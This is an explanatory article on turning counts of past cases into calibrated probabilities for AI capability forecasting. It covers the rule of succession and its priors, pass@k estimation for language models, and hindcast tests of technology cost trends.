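# Turning counts of past examples into calibrated probabilities in AI capability forecasting

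## What it takes to turn a count into a calibrated probability

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities rest largely on trend claims, meaning claims that a regularity seen in past cases will hold in new ones. A well-known example is that a language model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as a power of the computation used to train it. People usually back such claims with a count, such as the number of models the curve has fitted, the number of technologies in which a kind of sudden jump has occurred, or the number of years researchers have failed to reach a goal. Turning the count into a probability requires further assumptions, which mathematicians and philosophers have argued about since the eighteenth century.

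Suppose a research group fits a curve to its early models and uses it to predict the results of five later ones, and all five land within the margin of error the group allowed. People easily confuse the chance that the sixth model will also fit with the chance that the curve is a law, which would hold for every future model, or with how long the curve will last. Under the simplest assumptions, which go back to 1774, five successes give a probability of 86% that the sixth model fits, 50% that the next six all fit, and zero that the curve is a law.

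### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace treated each case as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success. He assumed that, before any trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. A distribution that expresses beliefs before the evidence comes in is called a prior, and Laplace's is the uniform prior. For a given p, the probability of five successes in a row is p⁵, and the probability of six is p⁶. Averaged over all values of p, these probabilities are 1/6 and 1/7. The chance of a sixth success after five is their ratio, (1/7) ÷ (1/6) = 6/7. The same calculation for s successes in n trials gives Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2).

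*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts the history of the formula, including the example that made it notorious. Laplace placed the beginning of history 5,000 years before his own time, counted 1,826,213 days since then, and put the odds of another sunrise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. Critics ridiculed him for it. But Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau point out in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) that Laplace himself recognised that the rule does not apply where other knowledge suggests a law. Knowing why the sun rises, for example, gives better grounds for expecting another sunrise than a count of past ones does.

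The 6/7 depends on the uniform prior as much as on the five models. Many common priors have the same effect as adding a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the real trials, which makes the chance of success on the next trial (s + a)/(n + a + b). Laplace's rule adds one of each. Jeffreys' prior adds half of each, and the resulting formula, given in Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, yields 5.5/6, or 11/12, for five out of five. Haldane's prior adds nothing and yields 5/5, or 1, though strictly this is a limit, because without a failure in the data the prior does not lead to a proper probability distribution for p. So the chance that the sixth model misses the curve is one in seven, one in twelve or zero, depending on the prior, and the five results don't determine which prior to use. With more cases, the difference becomes small in absolute terms. After 50 successes in 50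 trials, the chance of a miss is one in 52 under the uniform prior and one in 102 under Jeffreys' prior.

The uniform prior also has the awkward consequence that the rule gives 50% before any trials. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, points out that before George Washington took office, the rule would have put the chance of his resigning as president at 50%. The chapter recommends a prior with a more sensible starting value, which can often come from a broader class of events. A forecaster who expects curves of a certain kind to predict their next case only one time in ten might add one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures to the count. Five successes in five trials then give 6/15, or 40%. The problem is greatest for events that have never happened, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches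 people across most intellectual work), when forecasters count each year without it as a failed trial.

### Long runs and laws

If all n past cases succeeded, the uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + z + 1) that the next z cases will all succeed too. After five successes, this is 6/12 for six more and 6/60 for 54 more. In general, an unbroken run of n successes has an even chance of lasting another n + 1 cases, so the median forecast is that a regularity will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. This looks odd for sunrises, since 5,000 years of them give a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years, according to Zabell's correction of a calculation by the German philosopher Bobeck.

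Since the probability shrinks towards zero as z grows, no finite run of successes makes a universal law probable. The British philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out a version of this in 1918. Someone who examines m of N things and finds that all m share a property gets a probability of (m + 1)/(N + 1) that all N share it, which stays low until they have examined most of the N. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) quotes Jeffreys, who later called this preposterous because it would mean nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees will always bear apples.

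Zabell traces the result to the prior. A distribution spread evenly over all values of p gives no weight to the single value p = 1, so it treats the law as certainly false from the start, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Some writers accepted the consequence. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan held in 1838 that no finite experience could make it at all probable that the future would match the past for all time. Nine years later he described the rule's probabilities as minima, which other sources of knowledge may raise. (They may also lower them, as the example of Washington shows.)

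Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch changed the prior by giving the law itself a share of the initial probability. They did this in three papers, which MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Probability* dates to 1919, 1921 and 1923. Etz and Wagenmakers credit them with the idea, and credit Haldane's 1932 paper with an explicit formula for a prior that puts a lump of probability on one value and spreads the rest smoothly over the others.

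For the five models, half of the prior goes on the law that the curve always holds, and the other half is spread evenly over p. Five successes have probability 1 under the law and 1/6 under the even spread. The evidence therefore favours the law by six to one, raising its probability from 1/2 to 6/7. The sixth model is certain to fit if the law is true and has a 6/7 chance of fitting if it is false, so its overall probability of fitting is 6/7 × 1 + 1/7 × 6/7 = 48/49. Laplace's rule also gives 6/7, but as the probability that the next model will fit, whereas in the mixture 6/7 is the probability that every future model will fit. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for longer runs, which puts the probability that the next six models all fit at 13/14, compared with 1/2 under the uniform prior.

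The table compares the chance of success on the next trial under each prior.

| Prior | Before any trial | After 5 of 5 | After 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 6/7 (0.857) | 51/52 (0.981) |
| Jeffreys' | 1/2 | 11/12 (0.917) | 101/102 (0.990) |
| Haldane's | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| One imaginary success, nine imaginary failures | 1/10 | 2/5 (0.400) | 17/20 (0.850) |
| Half on "always holds", half uniform | 3/4 | 48/49 (0.980) | 2703/2704 (0.9996) |

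The law's prior probability is a matter of judgement, and it affects the law's posterior probability much more than the probability that the next case fits. With a prior of 1% instead of one half, five successes raise the law's probability to just under 6%, while the probability that the sixth model fits is 0.865, barely above Laplace's figure. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes how Jeffreys also considered giving separate prior probability to both extremes, "all" and "none". If these two share half of the prior equally, five successes give the law a probability of 3/4 and the next case 27/28.

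In one of Haldane's examples, the prior weight came from known facts. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12, where they recombine at a rate of exactly one half. Haldane therefore gave that rate a prior weight of 11/12. In his illustration, 160 recombinations among 400 seedlings reduced the weight to 0.028. AI forecasters rarely have a comparable inventory of curves from which to calculate a weight, and some trends should get no weight as laws that hold without limit. A test score cannot rise above 100%, so a rising straight line through test scores must bend somewhere. Forecasters can instead weigh the claim that the line will hold over a stated range.

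### Which cases to count

All these formulas assume that the cases, including the next one, are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Under the uniform prior, a success, a failure and two more successes have the probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20, and so does every other order of three successes and one failure. Zabell credits the English logician W. E. Johnson with introducing the assumption into the theory of induction in 1924. A few years later the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of cases as exchangeable must reason as if each case had the same unknown chance p, with some prior over p. The theorem does not specify which prior. In a finite series, exchangeability does not even guarantee that successes make further successes more likely. If an urn holds five black balls and one white,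 and the first five drawn are black, the remaining ball must be white, although the draws are exchangeable.

Exchangeability requires that the order of the cases make no difference, and a series of AI models seldom meets that condition. The models are ordered by size or date, and the one being forecast usually lies beyond the range of those used to draw the curve, because the curve is meant to forecast larger systems. If a curve failed for the three smallest models and held for the five largest, most people would trust it more than if it had failed for the three largest and held for the rest. A forecaster who thinks the order matters has to model the change from case to case, because a pooled count will mislead her.

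Cases may also share their causes. Five models that one laboratory trained on the same text with the same code carry less information than five from separate groups. If all five succeed but the last four merely repeat the first, there is really only one case, and Laplace's rule of succession gives the next a 2/3 probability of success. For situations in between, statisticians use an effective number of cases, which is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. When every pair among n cases has the same correlation r, the effective number for estimating an average is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.5, five cases count as 5/3 independent cases, and a thousand count as slightly less than two. As a rough guide, using the effective number in Laplace's rule gives a 73% probability of success after five successes with this correlation.

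Varied cases also help distinguish between competing explanations. Suppose one explanation is a general law that holds for every model, and the other is a local law that always holds for this laboratory's models but holds half the time elsewhere. Five successes at this laboratory have probability 1 under either law, so they don't change the odds between the two. One success at another laboratory doubles the odds in favour of the general law, and independent successes at five other laboratories multiply them by 32.

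Before doing any of this arithmetic, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable to the one at hand. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* estimates, from the standpoint of November 2021, the probability that Joe Biden would be president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Excluding the five that ended before the point Biden had reached gives 49 of 53, or 92%. Death rates at his age suggested an 85% chance that he would survive his term. These figures are fairly close, but a forecaster who defines the class more freely can get almost any probability. The chapter cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election, partly because it classed him with candidates who are good with the media but could never be president. No member of that class had ever won, and its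 definition already assumed that none could. The chapter recommends looking for the simplest classes available or averaging over many ways of drawing them.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the difficulty affects not only the frequency view of probability but also versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations. A forecaster who calls her 86% a degree of belief still has to decide what evidence to base it on. For the sixth model, she might count this group's five predictions, the predictions from every curve that anyone has fitted to similar models, or extrapolated trends in technology generally. The wider classes should include the curves that people abandoned. If 64 groups each had a curve that held with probability one half at every trial, on average two of them would see five successes in a row, and readers who heard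 only from those two would count ten successes and no failures.

A count also doesn't determine which regularity to project. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is first observed before a certain date and is green, or if it is not observed before then and is blue. If that date is still in the future, every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions give conflicting forecasts for emeralds first observed after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that learning by induction requires separating projectible predicates from others. The five models fit "the loss follows a power law" and "the loss follows a power law up to this size and is flat beyond it" equally well. The reason to prefer the plain power law is simplicity or theory, which the count does not supply.

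### Checking probabilities against outcomes

Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single outcome cannot establish calibration. Biden held office on 1 November 2024, but that doesn't show whether 84% or 92% was the better forecast. Ten outcomes are also weak evidence. If ten independent events each have an 80% chance, eight will happen on average, but seven or nine would be unsurprising. With a hundred such events, the count typically differs from 80 by about four, so a count of only 65 would be strong evidence that the forecaster was poorly calibrated.

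For forecasts in the form of ranges, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals a method gave for them. If a method's 90% intervals contain 13 of 20 outcomes, their coverage is 65%, and they are probably too narrow. One mistake that produces narrow intervals is using a confidence interval in place of a prediction interval. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about a fitted quantity, such as an average or a slope. A prediction interval is a range for a new observation, and it is wider because new observations scatter around the fit. For example, suppose five measurements with normally distributed errors have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying average extends 1.24 to either side of the measured average, and the 95% prediction interval for a sixth measurement extends 3.04.

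The Brier score, which Glenn W. Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If eight of ten trends continue, a forecaster who gave each of the ten an 80% chance of continuing scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16, and one who gave each a 95% chance scores about 0.18. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p.

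A forecaster can be well calibrated without telling one trend from another, but the Brier score rewards telling them apart. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the ten trends an 80% chance of continuing, while another gives five of them 100% and the other five 60%. If all five of the trends given 100% continue, and three of the five given 60% do, the two forecasters are equally well calibrated. But the second has a Brier score of 0.12 and the first has 0.16, where lower is better.

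One can use these measures to test the rule of succession on hypothetical curves whose chances of holding are known. Suppose 4,200 curves have chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 700 of them hold for five models in a row, and about 600 of those hold for a sixth. That is six in seven, or 86%, which is also the probability the rule gives. The rule is calibrated here because its prior matches the curves. If each of the 4,200 curves instead has a 50% chance of holding for each model, about 131 hold five times and about 66 of those hold a sixth time. The rule still gives 86%, but the frequency is 50%, because the derivation is still valid but its prior no longer matches the curves.

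The rule does worse when the chance of success changes along the way, because its probability keeps rising until the moment of failure. If every curve in some class holds for seven models and then levels off, the rule gives each curve an 8/9 chance of holding for the eighth model, and none of them does. Shared causes make calibration harder to test as well as harder to achieve. Suppose that a hundred trends depend on growth in computing power, and that in one year out of ten this growth stalls and all of them break for that year. A forecaster who gives each trend a 90% chance of holding every year is calibrated in the long run. But in nine years out of ten all hundred trends hold and she looks too cautious, while in the remaining year they all break and she looks far too confident. Because the trends hold or break together, her hundred forecasts for any one year amount to a single test of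 her calibration.

A forecaster who has the outcomes of many comparable curves can estimate the prior from them instead of assuming it. If the curves behaved like coin flips, the records of a few hundred would show that their chances cluster at one half, and she would learn to ignore a run of five. If the past data are good enough, she can get such records without waiting years by hindcasting, which means making forecasts with only the data available at a past date and scoring them on what followed.

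## Predicting success over many attempts from a small sample of attempts

In AI forecasting, repeated attempts by one fixed language model at the same problem come closest to the textbook case of repeated trials. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. If each attempt starts afresh, the attempts are exchangeable. The forecaster sees a small number of attempts and wants to estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in a much larger number of attempts, k.

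If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem with p = 1% has a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@1,000 of 99.996%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its test problems, which is the share of them the model is expected to solve at least once in k attempts.

Models can solve many more problems when given more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the programming problems in the CodeContests benchmark with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a correct attempt helps a user only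 if there is a way to identify it. Automatic tests do this for code. On MATH, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose the final answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest gain was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### Why the observed rate is not enough

Suppose a model fails at a problem 100 times in 100 attempts. Its observed success rate is 0, and putting p = 0 into the formula gives a pass@k of 0 for every k. But a p of 1% would produce 100 straight failures more than a third of the time. A plausible upper limit for p is the value at which 100 straight failures would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 2.95%. For n failures in n attempts, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If p is 2.95%, success within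 1,000 attempts is practically certain, so the 100 failures are compatible with pass@1,000 forecasts from 0 to almost 100%. The uniform prior behind Laplace's rule of succession gives a forecast of 91%, but this figure depends more on the prior than on the failures.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes an October 2025 test of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. The author randomly chose ten problems that GPT-5 had not solved in earlier runs and gave it 100 more attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. By the rule of three, the average success rate on the ten problems was probably below 0.3%. This calculation leaves out the earlier failures because the problems were chosen because of those failures. A problem with p = 0.3% would still have a 95% chance of being solved at least once in 1,000 attempts.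 The author drew a narrower conclusion, that there was no "gold mine" of problems GPT-5 would solve if it had 100 more chances.

Plugging in the observed rate also goes wrong when there are some successes. If p is 1%, pass@100 is 63%, but forecasts based on the observed rate in 100 attempts average only 47%, mainly because more than a third of such samples contain no success and give a forecast of 0. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out this consistent underestimate and gives an unbiased alternative. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate is the share of all sets of k attempts drawn from the n that include at least one success. For two successes in ten attempts and k = 5, this is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, compared with 67% from the observed rate. The method needs at least k attempts, so it cannot forecast success over more attempts than the sample contains.

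Averaging over problems produces the opposite error. Suppose a model has a 30% chance per attempt on nine problems and a 0.01% chance on a tenth. The average is 27%, and a forecaster who applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ to this average expects the model to solve everything within 1,000 attempts. The model will almost certainly solve the nine, but it has less than a 10% chance of solving the tenth, so pass@1,000 is about 91%. Both errors follow from Jensen's inequality, which *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies to problems with unequal success rates. Because the formula rises steeply and then flattens as p increases, applying it to the average p gives a higher result than applying it to each problem's p and averaging the results.

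Brown and colleagues found that −log(pass@k) often fell roughly as a power of k. When pass@k is near 1, this quantity is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved. On any single problem, however, the chance of still having no success falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by how difficulty varies across problems. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those whose success rate per attempt, p, is below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below some small value x is proportional to xᵇ, the unsolved share falls in proportion to 1/kᵇ. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the results implies this distribution of very hard problems. A forecast for large k therefore depends on problems that usually show no successes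 in a small sample.

### Fitting the spread of difficulty

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) try to forecast pass@k when the budget allows far fewer than k attempts per problem. They criticise two existing methods.

In log-log regression, the forecaster estimates pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts made, plots the estimates on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line through them. These estimates all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent observations. On a problem with both successes and failures, the estimate for any one k determines all the others, so a hundred points can carry no more information than a single count. Ordinary regression also assumes that the points have equal variance, which these do not. And the results may not follow a power law, or may do so only at large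 k. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.99/k + 0.01/k^0.1. Between one and ten attempts it falls almost exactly as 1/k, and a power law drawn through those two points predicts that 0.12% will be unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.60%, because the slowly falling second term dominates by then.

The other method comes from Schaeffer and colleagues. They described the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β, and added a third parameter for the highest success rate. Since a beta density cannot handle an observed rate of exactly 0, they sorted the observed rates into bins and fitted the curve to the number of problems in each bin. They used the curve to estimate the exponent b. Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extended it to forecasting pass@k. When they tested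 it on simulated problems with evenly spread success rates, the fitted curve put too many problems near zero, which makes forecasts for large k too low.

Their own method keeps the beta distribution but fits it directly to the counts. If a problem's p comes from a beta distribution, the probability of s successes in n attempts is C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β)/B(α, β), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s attempts from n and B is the beta function. In this beta-binomial model, zero successes is an ordinary outcome and needs no bins. The forecaster finds the α and β that make the observed counts on all the problems most probable, then averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution. α and β are the imaginary successes and failures of Laplace's rule and its variants, but the forecaster estimates them from the data.

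Kazdan and colleagues also change how attempts are divided among problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. An easy problem soon gets its first success, then gets no more attempts until every other problem has one. Easy problems need few attempts because whether a problem's success rate p is 25% or 75% barely affects a forecast for a large number of attempts k. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of attempts for a problem is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), which is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.05% when k is 1,000. If the model has no chance of solving some problem, the fewest-successes rule will eventually give that problem all the remaining attempts. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every p is above zero.

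They tested the forecasts on stored results with 10,000 attempts at each problem from CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests). They fitted each method to a small part of the data and compared its forecasts, for k between 10 and 1,000, with the rates in the full data. Their method's forecasts were the closest across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and actual rate) was less than a tenth of the alternatives', so its typical error was less than about a third as large.

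The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the regression that Kazdan and colleagues specify makes log(pass@k) a straight line in log k, so its forecasts can exceed 100%. They often did, and Kazdan and colleagues capped them at 100%. The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted cannot exceed 100%, so it may have performed better. Second, the new method combined a new fitting procedure with a new sampling rule, while the other methods divided their attempts evenly across problems. Kazdan and colleagues say they could hardly isolate the effect of the sampling rule on the real data. In simulations, the sampling rule helped greatly when there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones, and little or not at all when most problems were hard.

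### A worked example

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 problems and succeeds 100 times in all. It never succeeds on 47 of the problems, succeeds once on 26, twice on 14, and three or more times on the other 13. A beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 9 gives nearly these numbers. Its average is α/(α + β), or 10%, which matches the overall success rate. With α = 1, the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that all k attempts at a problem fail, simplifies to β/(β + k), so the forecast for pass@100 is 1 − 9/109, or 92%.

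The table compares this forecast with others based on the same average success rate, including one from a beta distribution with more very hard problems.

| Attempts per problem | Each problem's observed rate | 10% for every problem | Beta, α = 1, β = 9 | Beta, α = 0.5, β = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 53% | 45% |
| 100 | 53% | 99.997% | 92% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 100% | 99.1% | 93.5% |

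Forecasts based on each problem's observed success rate never exceed 53%, because they give the 47 problems without a success no chance of being solved. Treating every problem as average makes the forecasts too high. The two beta distributions differ less at ten attempts than at 100, and at 1,000 the unsolved share is 0.9% with α = 1 and 6.5% with α = 0.5. The original sample isn't enough to distinguish them reliably. With α = 0.5, the expected number of problems without a success after ten attempts is about 55 instead of 47, and chance alone typically moves this number by about five.

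### What a small sample leaves open

Testing more problems would help to choose between these two curves, but would not establish that difficulty follows a beta distribution. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, even with an unlimited number of problems. For example, a 50% success rate with one attempt per problem is consistent with a pass@2 of 75%, if every problem has p = 1/2, or of 50%, if half the problems are always solved and half never are.

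Singh and Singh measured how much this matters in the data from Brown and colleagues. They calculated the range of failure rates at k = 1,000 compatible with the results of 16 attempts per problem, leaving aside the noise from having few problems. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the highest compatible rate was over 2,600 times the lowest. Across the four model-benchmark pairs they studied, the smallest such ratio was 1.5. With 64 attempts per problem, the range on MATH shrank to about 3%, so extra attempts at the same problems can narrow a range that would remain even with more problems.

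They also found that the beta-binomial model understated the remaining failures on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by a factor of at least 85 under one way of treating the reference data. The cause was a single problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to a sample of such results assigns little probability to one extreme exception. Because that problem adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate at k = 1,000, the error has a negligible effect on the squared differences that Kazdan and colleagues report, even though it is large for anyone who needs to know how often the model will still fail.

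Problems that a model can never solve cause a similar difficulty. A beta distribution gives essentially every problem some chance of being solved, so its forecast approaches 100% as the number of attempts, k, grows. On 87 of 140 CodeContests problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts. The rule of three puts the chance of success per attempt, p, below about 0.03% for each of these problems, but cannot show whether it is zero. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues studied statistical models that explicitly assign a share of problems no chance of success. They found this particularly informative where many success rates were close to zero.

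Forecasters can test all these methods because attempts are easy to repeat. They can hide most of 10,000 stored attempts, forecast from the rest, and check the forecast against the hidden attempts within minutes. They could also use the same data to test coverage, which a low squared error does not guarantee. Kazdan and colleagues note that with 10,000 attempts they cannot measure success rates below about one in 10,000, and that AI companies need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude larger than those they tested.

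The forecasts also hold only while p stays fixed. A longer time limit, a new tool or a different scoring program changes p, and the formula does not apply to a model that learns from its failed attempts. A new model has its own success rates. Brown and colleagues found that models from one family had curves of similar shape, shifted along the axis of attempts. An older model's curve may therefore suggest the shape of its successor's, but only attempts by the new model can establish how far the curve shifts. New problems may also be harder than those in the sample, or have a different spread of difficulty. Each benchmark, however many attempts it includes, counts as one case for judging whether a beta distribution will work on the next benchmark, and Kazdan and colleagues had three.

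## Technology cost trends: forecasts tested on 53 technologies

Technology cost records supply far more cases than the three benchmarks that Kazdan and colleagues had. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used records for 53 technologies to measure the errors of simple extrapolation. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity doubled or tripled over the decades they examined. The price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond were answering a sceptic who doubts that past trends will continue and asks how anyone can know that coal will not become cheap over the next 20 years and solar expensive again.

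Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts by extending each technology's cost trend from every possible starting year, and measured how far each hindcast missed. They offer no reason why a trend must continue. The distribution of misses gives a probability for a miss of any size, without a cut-off for success. The rule of succession requires a cut-off because it needs a yes or no for each case, so someone must first decide how close a trend has to come to the actual costs to count as having continued.

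### Shocks that last

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, the natural logarithm of that cost, y, falls in a straight line over time. A change of −0.10 in y means the cost fell by about 10%.

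Forecasters usually fit a line through all the points, y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t, where μ is the slope and e_t is the deviation in year t. The deviations are independent, so one year's deviation has no effect on later years. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t. Each year, the cost changes from its previous value by the drift μ plus a random shock n_t with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate because the cost doesn't tend to return to an earlier trend line.

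Suppose a technology has been getting 10% cheaper each year, and a shortage then leaves its cost 20% above the trend line. A forecaster using the fitted line expects the cost to return to the line next year. A forecaster using the random walk expects a 10% fall from the new, higher cost, which would keep it about 20% above the old line indefinitely. Unlike the random walk, the fitted line would be as accurate 20 years ahead as one year ahead if its slope were known exactly, which few people would believe of any technology. On these data, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

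### How the errors grow

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to get an estimate of the drift, written μ̂, and add τ times that estimate to the latest value of y. The forecast can miss because μ̂ differs from the true drift, and because new shocks arrive before the target date:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ})

Each yearly change has variance K², so an average of m independent changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, and multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The mistaken drift therefore contributes K²τ²/m. The new shocks are independent of each other, so their variances add up to K²τ. They are also independent of the past shocks that distorted μ̂, which means that the two contributions can simply be added:

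expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead from five past changes, the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10. With 16 past changes it is 5 + 25/16, or about 6.6, and with unlimited data it is 5. More observations reduce the error in the slope but not the uncertainty from future shocks. The table gives the bracket for other horizons.

| Years ahead (τ) | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | Unlimited data |
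|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 20 | 100 | 45 | 20 |

A long record of past costs hardly improves a forecast of next year's cost. But in a 20-year forecast based on only five yearly changes, four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend's slope.

The forecaster doesn't know K either and must estimate it from the same m changes. This multiplies the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and about 1.15 for 16. If the shocks are normal, the scaled errors follow a Student distribution, which resembles the normal but has more frequent large values. With m = 5, 95% of the scaled errors should fall within 2.78 of zero, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

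Farmer and Lafond pool errors from very different technologies by dividing each error by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. In their data K is about 0.02 for milk and 0.15 for solar modules, so for a five-year forecast from five changes, a miss of about 6% on milk counts the same as a miss of about 60% on solar. If the model is right, the scaled errors for every technology and horizon come from the same distribution. This lets them test the model on thousands of errors together, although most of the individual series are too short for a test.

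Technologies that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, K, the typical size of the shocks, was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so a technology whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year would typically have shocks of about 0.4. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance.

### The hindcasts

Most of the data came from a Santa Fe Institute database of technology costs, whose compilers took what they could find in the literature. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 series. They kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant at the 10% level and dropped the other 13, including crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. Chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium, make up 39 of the 53. The others include transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer.

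They set m at 5, so that each forecast used only six years of data, and made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 hindcasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted value.

Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to autocorrelation, a tendency for years of unusually fast progress to follow one another. They revised the model so that each yearly change contains that year's new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ = 0.63, a shock that raises the cost by 10% this year raises it by roughly another 6% next year, and the whole increase persists. Over long horizons, this multiplies the expected squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9, which closes the gap. The revision increased the stated uncertainty without changing how the forecasts were made.

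With this θ, the pooled errors were close to a Student distribution. Data simulated from the model deviated from that distribution at least as much as the real data did in 16% to 21% of cases, depending on the measure of distance. This comparison checks the coverage of all the intervals at once. At long horizons, though, the forecasts were somewhat too optimistic, as costs fell less than predicted. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias was small enough to be due to chance.

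Forecast errors also kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from m = 4 to m = 16, by about as much as the formula predicts. If rates of progress had changed often, as the sceptic worries, adding old data would have made the forecasts worse. The series do contain breaks, where a cost changes direction or speed, and the hindcasts include the resulting errors. But the breaks were not large or common enough to make the old data useless.

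### How much the test proves

Selecting only improving series made the test easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond applied their significance test to each complete series, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in 1950 could not have known which technologies would still show significant improvement decades later. If a cost fell for six years and then climbed back, which is the kind of reversal the sceptic has in mind, the series was likely to be among the 13 they dropped. Including those series would probably have made the optimism at long horizons worse. Farmer and Lafond checked their choice of data by repeatedly discarding half of the technologies at random, and the growth of the errors hardly changed, but every sample came from the same 53 technologies.

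The selection matters less for solar modules, whose long record easily passes the test, than for a technology with only five or six years of falling costs, which may turn out to belong with the 13 that failed it.

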